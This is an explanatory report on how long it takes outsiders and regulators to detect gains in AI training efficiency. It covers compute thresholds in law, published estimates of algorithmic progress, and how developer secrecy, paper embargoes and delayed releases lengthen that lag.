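# The delay between gains in AI training efficiency and outside evidence of them

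## What does it mean for an efficiency gain to go unseen?

To train a large AI model, a developer runs a vast number of arithmetic operations over text and other data. The number needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling because developers find better algorithms, data and training methods. They mostly find these improvements in private. Researchers who track the pace of AI and officials who regulate it learn of them later, and often must infer them from indirect evidence. This delay matters for policy because several laws identify powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them.

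### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and for language models they have a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore requires about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

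The rule works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% off the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count that allows for long texts and other complications. The European Commission's guidelines include a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists it at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the same figure the rule gives. Many recent models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which switches on only some of the parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula.

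Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is typically 20% to 60%. The two methods agree closely when all the inputs are known, and usually agree to within a factor of two when some are guessed. The developer has all of these numbers in its records, but an outsider may have none of them.

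Suppose the developer of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model finds a better way to filter its training data, and the filter cuts the compute needed for any given ability to a third, which is a threefold efficiency gain. The developer can then train an equally able model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or use 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP again and get a model that would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without the filter. That last figure is the new model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date, here the day before the filter. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the result an "access effect" when the same ability gets cheaper and a "performance effect" when the same money buys more ability.

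Real gains are less uniform than a flat factor of three. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that the textbook picture assumes the same saving at every size of model. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports those experiments, concludes that any measure of efficiency depends strongly on the reference point. A developer's efficiency therefore can't be given as a single number without also stating what it is compared with and at what scale.

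Ho also suspects that most recent gains come from better data rather than better algorithms. Part of that is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This saves compute, but the teacher has to be trained first, and the accounting that Erben and colleagues recommend leaves the teacher's training out of the smaller model's total.

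### Thresholds, caps and what efficiency does to them

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, contained the first one in force, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text of the provision, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider takes on extra duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can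 calculate training compute before training starts, and an authority can in principle check it without seeing how the model works. The law journal article treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and warns against reading it as a measure of danger.

A compute cap is a stricter thing. It is a threshold above which the law forbids training altogether.

Efficiency gains weaken both. The filtered model in the example used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Its effective compute is 1.8 × 10²⁵, so before the filter existed, only a model above the threshold could have matched it. Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when developments such as "algorithmic improvements" make that necessary, and it can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. A bare compute cap doesn't allow for classification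 by capability, so each efficiency gain raises the ability that a developer can lawfully reach while the cap stays the same.

Adjusting the threshold to offset efficiency gains requires knowing how large those gains have been. In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised raising the European threshold to 10²⁶, mainly so that regulators could concentrate on a manageable number of frontier models. They assumed, among other things, that training compute was still growing faster than efficiency, though they flagged the measurement as highly uncertain. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that the company had favoured 10²⁵ since June, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*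 (2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, according to 机器之心. The 2025 advice was reasonable given the public evidence at the time, but that evidence was probably already out of date for Anthropic, at least.

The same disclosure unsettled people who favour international limits on AI. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might soon fit on clusters too small for anyone to watch. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less sure. Nesov reasoned that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if later methods save a factor of three, a model of that level still takes 10²⁶ FLOP. The disagreement depends on these two figures, but both are Nesov's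 guesses, and neither commenter had a way to look them up.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

"Algorithmic progress" can mean either frontier progress, which is new abilities at the largest scale of training, or catch-up progress, which is existing abilities at lower cost. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes the two, mainly because one is easier to measure than the other.

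Outsiders can see an efficiency gain from catch-up, when a later model matches an earlier one's score with less training compute. If one model reaches a certain score with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a year later another reaches the same score with 2 × 10²⁴, the saving is threefold. The calculation needs only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. It can overstate the advance if the first model was inefficient for its time, an objection that a commenter raised under the LessWrong version of the MIRI post.

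When a new frontier model outperforms everything before it, its developer has usually changed both the methods and the size of the training run. Measuring how much the methods contributed would require training a model of the same size with last year's methods, and hardly anyone would pay for that. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods at several sizes and extrapolate, sometimes over a wide range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolated from experiments at up to 10¹⁸ FLOP to draw conclusions about 10²³ FLOP.

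The two also move at different speeds. Followers can distil from the leader's model, and they know from the leader's success that the goal is reachable, both of which speed up catch-up. (Published estimates of the yearly gain run from about threefold to about sixtyfold, partly because some measure one thing and some the other.)

An improvement in a model and the efficiency gain behind it become visible at different times. Suppose a leading developer uses a data filter in training its largest model. On release day everyone can see that the model is better, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the filter. A year later a smaller company works out a similar filter, matches a well-known older model with a third of the compute and publishes the details. Outsiders now have a clean comparison and record a threefold gain. They date it to the smaller company's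 release, although the leading developer has by then been using the filter for more than a year.

### From first use to a changed rule

The detection lag is the time from a developer's first use of an efficiency gain to the first reliable outside estimate that includes it. First use includes the small test runs in which the developer finds that the method works, so the lag begins well before any product exists. The table follows the data filter through the stages, using invented dates.

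| Stage | Date | Months since first use | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs show that the filter works | 1 March 2027 | 0 | Nothing |
| A major training run starts, with the filter | 1 June 2027 | 3 | Perhaps that a run is under way |
| The developer releases the model | 1 November 2027 | 8 | That a better model exists |
| Benchmark scores and a compute estimate are available | 1 February 2028 | 11 | Its ability and, roughly, its cost |
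| An outside estimator publishes an efficiency estimate | 1 May 2028 | 14 | The gain |
| A recalibrated threshold takes effect | 1 November 2028 | 20 | The gain, now in the rule |

In March the developer trains a few small models with and without the filter and compares their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text after its first stage of training. The models trained with the filter reach the same loss with a third of the compute. From then on, the company knows about the gain, at least at small scale.

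The major run then takes up the summer. Erben and colleagues say a state-of-the-art run usually takes two to four months, and the example assumes three, plus two more for later training and testing. Models can stay at this stage for some time. When Anthropic published its internal curves on 4 December 2026, 机器之心 counted three unreleased models on them, dated August, September and November.

After the release, outsiders run the model on benchmarks and try to estimate its training compute from what is known about its size or the developer's chips. An outside estimator, a person or organization without access to the developer's records, then has to combine these figures with those of other models, because a single model could be a fluke. In the example, the detection lag ends on 1 May 2028, after 14 months.

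A regulator can only begin at that point. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. If the May estimate just misses one review, the regulator has to wait for the next, and the filter is 20 months old by the time the new threshold takes effect. By then the developer has moved on to other methods that the estimate doesn't include.

A developer can shorten the delay by publishing its own figures. In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before. The public therefore learned of the change about nine months after it began. The work behind it must have started even earlier, because the models are dated by release. It is unclear how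 much of the change came from efficiency, since larger training runs also lower the loss.

A gain does not become public once one outsider has seen it. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still share its broad conclusions about risk, but someone estimating efficiency, or a regulator who has to justify a new threshold, cannot use redacted figures. For them, a gain is unseen until it appears in evidence they can examine and cite.

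### Why a good score is not enough

The model with the data filter comes out on 1 November 2027 and tops the benchmarks. An outsider who believes the run took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP will find a threefold efficiency gain. One who believes it took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP will find no gain, since the old methods would have produced the same scores with that much compute. Any error in the compute estimate causes an error in the efficiency estimate, and an estimate of compute that is too high hides the gain.

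Training compute is usually the figure that outsiders lack. Ho lists a compute estimate, a measure of capability and a release date as the minimum for each model in a dataset, and says that the compute is often unknown. Developers keep it secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish conceded that publishing even Anthropic's rough figure had a downside. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share loss curves either.

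Nesov's reply to backslashN shows how one rough figure can change an outside estimate of efficiency. Nesov had guessed that training the Claude Opus 4 models took the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then cut the guess to about 25,000 after Anthropic's statement. The models hadn't changed and their scores had been public for months, but the new guess implied that Anthropic had needed half as much hardware to reach those scores as Nesov first thought.

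## How do outsiders estimate training efficiency, and how old is each estimate?

Outside estimators collect figures for dozens or hundreds of models and fit a trend through them, because comparing just two models can mislead. They can include a model only after someone has released and tested it.

### Halving every eight months

The best-known figure is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on:

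L = E + A / N^p + B / T^q

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model gets larger and trains on more tokens. A, B, p and q are constants found by fitting the formula to data.

To account for time, they treated better methods as if they added parameters and data without adding compute. A parameter or token counts for more in a 2022 model than in a 2012 model, and the value of each grows at a steady yearly rate. They fitted the two rates that best explain the losses of models of many sizes and dates. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For instance, if effective parameters and effective tokens each doubled every 16 months, effective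 compute would double every eight months.

They gathered results for more than 400 models on three long-established collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models had all the data the equation needs. They then tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave the eight-month estimate, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

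This result is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pretraining, not fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning or anything else developers do to a model afterwards. It also assumes a single constant rate from 2012 to 2023, so a burst of progress in the last year of the data would hardly have changed it.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or do mathematics. Benchmarks are closer to the abilities people care about, but each covers only a narrow range of difficulty, so models too weak for it all score near zero and models too strong for it all score near the maximum.

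Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks.

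On the resulting capability index, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. If the difficulty were 0, both models would score above 99%, and the saturated benchmark would barely distinguish them.

Nothing so far involves compute. That enters in a second equation:

C = k log F + b

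F is training compute, and the logarithm is natural. The constant k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that were trained with the same methods and differ only in size. Three such families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

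With k in hand, b follows for any model with a known capability and a compute estimate. Among models at the frontier, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Now take two models of equal capability, released a year apart. Setting their two equations equal gives

log(F₁ / F₂) = Δb / k = 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77

and e to the power 1.77 is about 5.9. The later model therefore needs about a sixth of the compute, and this is where the headline rate of six times a year comes from.

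The range around that six runs from 1, which would mean no efficiency gain, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which affects the estimate in two ways. If k is low, added compute improves capability only a little, so the fit attributes more of each year's improvement to better methods. Matching each unit of b then also takes more compute. Much of the result depends on twelve Llama models, all from one company. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4 times a year, with an interval of 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and a rate of 20, with an interval of 7 to 50. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

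Other ways of analyzing the same data give different estimates. Estimating k from all models at once, whatever their recipe, gives a gain of only 2.7 times a year for frontier models. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. Directly comparing models of similar capability gives anything from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. These comparisons can be badly wrong when the models were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that month would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million, times a year.

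### How soon would anyone notice a change of pace?

The Rosetta Stone paper also tested how quickly its index would reveal a sudden speed-up, using simulated data for which the true capabilities were known. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years, with capability rising steadily until the start of 2027 and twice as fast from then on. Each simulation scored every model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and added noise. The index was then fitted without using the true capabilities. The speed-up counted as detected if the best line through the frontier models had a bend and was sufficiently steeper after it than before.

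The method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference. The method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

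On average, the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no speed-up. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If a real doubling happened in one period out of five and the method never missed one, it would raise 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones over 100 periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for investigation by other means.

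Even a correct alarm would not be evidence of an efficiency gain, because the test measures capability without accounting for compute.

In addition to running simulations, the researchers applied the method to actual models and found that frontier capability rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. The paper reporting this acceleration appeared in December 2025, about 20 months later. That gap is not a fair measure of the method's speed, because it includes time spent inventing the method. The acceleration would not have triggered an alarm in any case, because 1.95 is just below the twofold threshold the researchers had set. They also found that someone who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

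Another year and a half of data has not made the date very precise either. Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on models released up to December 2025 and put the bend at 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval spanning 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024. It estimated the speed-up at 1.85 times, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.1. One likely reason the timing is still uncertain is that very few models define the frontier. Epoch AI's data covered 149 models over four years, and only 17 of them set a new record.

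The cause is also uncertain. Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first, in September 2024, after the end of the interval. The estimated start of the speed-up could easily be several months too early because it is based on so few data points, or something else may have caused it.

By April 2026 there was strong evidence that AI progress had sped up. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later models. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. A separate line for reasoning models, rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models, fit best. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a rate. The three measures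 that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. The fourth, which showed no acceleration, gives models only five attempts to write working code, with no outside tools.

The simulations count detection time from a model's release and assume its scores are available that day, so they exclude any earlier months of private use. In the earlier example, benchmark scores for the model with the data filter became available 11 months after the developer first used the filter. Adding two to three months for detection brings the total to 13 or 14 months. Even this total assumes that enough other models with the same improvement have appeared to change the trend.

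### Does the gain depend on scale?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the inventions behind the eight-month figure, which, compounded from 2012 to 2023, implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient. They took a small modern Transformer, removed its improvements, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements individually cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten. Adding estimates from other papers still left the total under 100.

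They argue that much of the missing gain comes from two changes that save more compute as models grow. The first was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, the leading earlier design. The second, known as the move from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling, corrected how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. They extrapolate that, at 2023 levels of compute, the first change multiplies efficiency by 352 and the second by 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which they think could come from better data, errors in their extrapolation or many smaller inventions.

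If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what looks like steady invention is growth in compute. A developer that adopted the Transformer once and then only built bigger models would seem to become more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM. They give the example of mixture-of-experts models, whose advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as the models get larger, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, a yearly gain of zero.

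A reasonable reply is that the 2024 dataset contains models of different sizes from the same years, so in principle the fit can separate the effect of time from that of compute. A commenter on Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which discusses the MIT findings, made this point but added that time and compute rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy. Byrnes answered that the original researchers had made no mistake, but that their procedure has a property that makes its result easy to misread. Byrnes says that Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, has since mostly endorsed the MIT argument.

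The newer method has the same weakness, because its second equation uses one k for every scale. An invention that cuts the compute needed by a factor of three at 10²¹ FLOP is therefore assumed to cut it by the same factor at 10²⁵ FLOP. Ho, Denain and colleagues say that this may be wrong and that they had too little data to check. This is a serious gap for anyone setting a compute threshold, since the thresholds in force apply to the largest models, while controlled experiments use tiny ones.

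### Sixteen times a year, or sixty?

The highest of the prominent estimates is for catch-up progress, the rate at which the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. For *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tracked the least compute used to train a model to each of a series of capability levels over time. Capability scores came from an index that averages ten benchmarks, and compute figures came from Epoch AI's database.

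The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2x to about 30,000x a year. The weighted average was nearly 60x, using weights Scher chose by judgement, and the median was 16x. Scher's overall estimate for the coming year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

The critic who had raised the problem of inefficient starting models thought two of them, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Grok 3 does set the starting point for the level with the 30,000-fold rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim that they were the main driver, but noted that removing just two data points had still changed the average considerably.

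They also disagreed about which method to trust more. Scher pointed out that the main Rosetta Stone estimate depends on 12 Llama models, while the direct comparison in its appendix uses more. The critic thought the number of models didn't matter, because a method whose results vary so much with small choices is unreliable however many models it uses. Their forecasts of the saving over the following year were fairly close, at 20 times for Scher and about 13 times for the critic.

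A deeper disagreement was about whether to count the computation a model does in use. Reasoning models do much more computation per answer than older models, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from moving computation from training to use. The critic saw this as a reason to discount the rate. Scher thought it mattered little for the most dangerous uses, because a single task usually costs so little to run that what matters is whether the model can do it at all. Scher's approach is more relevant to a threshold based on training compute, because computation after release does not count towards the total. Some of the input compute figures were also wrong, and newer models may have trained on material close to the benchmarks.

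### Similar numbers for different things

Byrnes noticed that three well-known estimates nearly agree. The 2024 paper estimates that compute needs halve every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means compute needs would halve every six months. Another study found that the algorithms for running a model, rather than training it, improve about threefold a year. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence and that the three estimates describe different processes.

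In this account, improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer with well-chosen settings, have contributed less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. Better training data is a separate source of gains that the eight-month figure mostly leaves out. A carefully chosen collection of textbooks and explanations may help a model pass exams without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia.

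A third source is engineering that keeps chips busy. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of peak speed, then buys more, and the figure drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60%, they might well call that a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but an outsider who has already counted the extra chips would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that some of Amodei's fourfold annual gain is of this kind. That rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes does not find credible, though a commenter noted that Amodei had offered it only as the current pace.

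A small open project called nanochat provides a rough check. It matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses, and Byrnes disclaims any experience of training language models, but they show how much the estimate depends on what one includes. Hardware prices don't affect a count of FLOP. Excluding them and the engineering reduces the saving from 600-fold to 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

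Critics replied that Byrnes relied too heavily on the MIT experiments, which tested only a few inventions. They said recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others. One of the MIT researchers answered that those inventions matter but came too late for a study of the period up to 2023. Byrnes had meanwhile raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5x in the essay's first version to 10x in its second.

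### The age of the evidence

The table gives the date of the newest data behind each estimate.

| Study | Last data | Published | Age of data in December 2026 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Mid-2023 | March 2024 | About 3½ years | 2.8× (1.8 to 5.3), pretraining only |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods up to 2023 | 2025, revised 2026 | About 3 years | 2.1×, pretraining only |
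| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | December 2025 | About 1 year | 6× (1 to 50), benchmark ability |
| Scher | 29 September 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 14 months | 16× to 60×, catch-up |
| Byrnes | Early 2026 | February 2026 | About 10 months | 1.3×, learning algorithms only |

Publication was fairly quick. Scher's post came out less than three months after the newest model in it, and the 2024 paper took perhaps nine months. Most of the estimates' age comes from the time since publication, during which people have kept citing them. OpenAI has disclosed an acceleration in pretraining that began in February 2026, and most of the data behind these estimates predate it.

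The date of the newest model can also make an estimate look more current than it is. The Rosetta Stone rate includes models from autumn 2025, but its k comes entirely from the Llama families, the latest of which Meta released in July 2024. If the relation between compute and capability has changed since then, the rate is wrong even though it includes newer models.

Estimates can also change when no new model has appeared. This happened with METR's "time horizon", although it measures ability and not efficiency. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined it as the time that people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The paper found it doubling about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace, around four months, in 2024. In January 2026, METR replaced part of its set of tasks (METR, 2026). The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days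 on the old set and 89 on the new one, which raises the implied growth from about 10-fold a year to about 17-fold. METR considered the new tasks an improvement, but thought the two sets probably differed slightly in their spread of difficulty and so measured slightly different trends.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. This is longer than the January figure, but it doesn't show that progress slowed, because METR had introduced new, harder tasks in the meantime. A fair comparison would need the same models measured on the same tasks.

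## How much delay do secrecy, late publication and staged releases add?

Developers control when outsiders can test a model and learn how much compute was used to train it. They can withhold the compute figure, hold back papers that explain a new method, or use a finished model privately for months before anyone else can test it.

### What developers stopped disclosing

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, number of training tokens and training compute. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

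Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured such disclosure since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Part of the recent fall comes from stricter scoring, because the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 items unchanged and made several others stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and Anthropic was among those that stopped.

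The table shows what share of the items in three categories some of the companies disclosed about their flagship models of May 2025.

| Developer and model | Compute | Model information | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI Grok 3 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alibaba Qwen 3 | 11% | 75% | 20% |
| Meta Llama 4 | 22% | 75% | 20% |
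| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 75% | 20% |
| IBM Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only IBM and the company Writer disclosed the compute of the final training run. Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek didn't, but they released their models' parameters and said how much data they had used, so anyone can estimate the compute. This method doesn't work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least.

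Public databases have the same gap. Epoch AI counts only announced models whose training compute it can estimate, so its totals leave out unreleased models and released models with too little public information for an estimate. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in its records is Grok 3, from February 2025. That date depends on an outside estimate because xAI disclosed no compute figure.

Most of the secrecy hasn't ended, so it is hard to say how long it lasts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 but didn't give its upper limit for most of the year's models until December, ten months later, and that limit may not apply to Opus 4.6. In November 2026, OpenAI released pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5, which was then about four years old.

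### Embargoes on papers

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The article, as reproduced by Slashdot, said the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers altogether, including those with sensitive information about its Gemini models. The six-month limit therefore applies only to papers the company publishes, and the blocked papers have no release date. Both accounts rely on what researchers told the *Financial Times*.

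One DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that the company would no longer publish something like the 2017 Transformer paper. The Transformer accounts for the largest single gain in the MIT estimate, and outsiders could study it straight away because Google published it.

An embargo hardly delays a statistical estimate based on scores and compute, since neither comes from a research paper. It delays evidence from catch-up more. If a smaller company would have learned of the data filter from a paper, a six-month embargo postpones its cheaper model by six months, along with the clean comparison that outsiders need. An embargo also delays experiments that test one invention at a time, because outsiders can't test a method they haven't heard of.

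Other companies' rules are less clear. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Such control affects the people best placed to notice an efficiency gain early, but it isn't an embargo with a fixed length.

Even routine documents can be late. Google published a six-page model card, a short technical description, for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing a public preview, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). That delay hardly matters for an efficiency estimate. The documents' content matters more, and Google scored zero for model information in that year's transparency index.

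### From the end of training to release

GPT-4 still has the best-documented delay between the end of training and release. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, and released it on 14 March 2023. For about seven months, only OpenAI and a few partners and invited testers could use the model, so nobody else could measure it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that staff could use a first early version of the model from 24 February 2026. The card came out six weeks later, on 7 April. The date of first internal use only approximates the end of training, since the main run must have ended earlier and Anthropic may have kept refining the model afterwards.

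After those six weeks, outsiders had the scores but still couldn't get the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic limited access to a group of partners called Project Glasswing, who were to use the model to find and fix software weaknesses, and announced no plans for a commercial release. The company had never before published a model card without selling the model. Anthropic also rated the model on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, and revised the card a day later to make clear that its version differed from the public one. Outside estimators could have used these figures but couldn't have checked them.

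One report suggests a much longer wait, of about six months. In August 2026, Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* quoted Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Anthropic had finished training a model called "Metis" in February and still hadn't formally released it. The claim has only one source, and "Metis" could be a garbled "Mythos", since the month matches.

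Governments can also add to the delay. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. Such a release has no single date, and the first customers may have the model weeks before an independent evaluator does.

Some models may never be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. The oldest of the three unreleased models on Anthropic's December chart dates from August, so at least three months had passed. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic also told Mills that it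 had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, which lengthens the wait between the small test runs and the main run.

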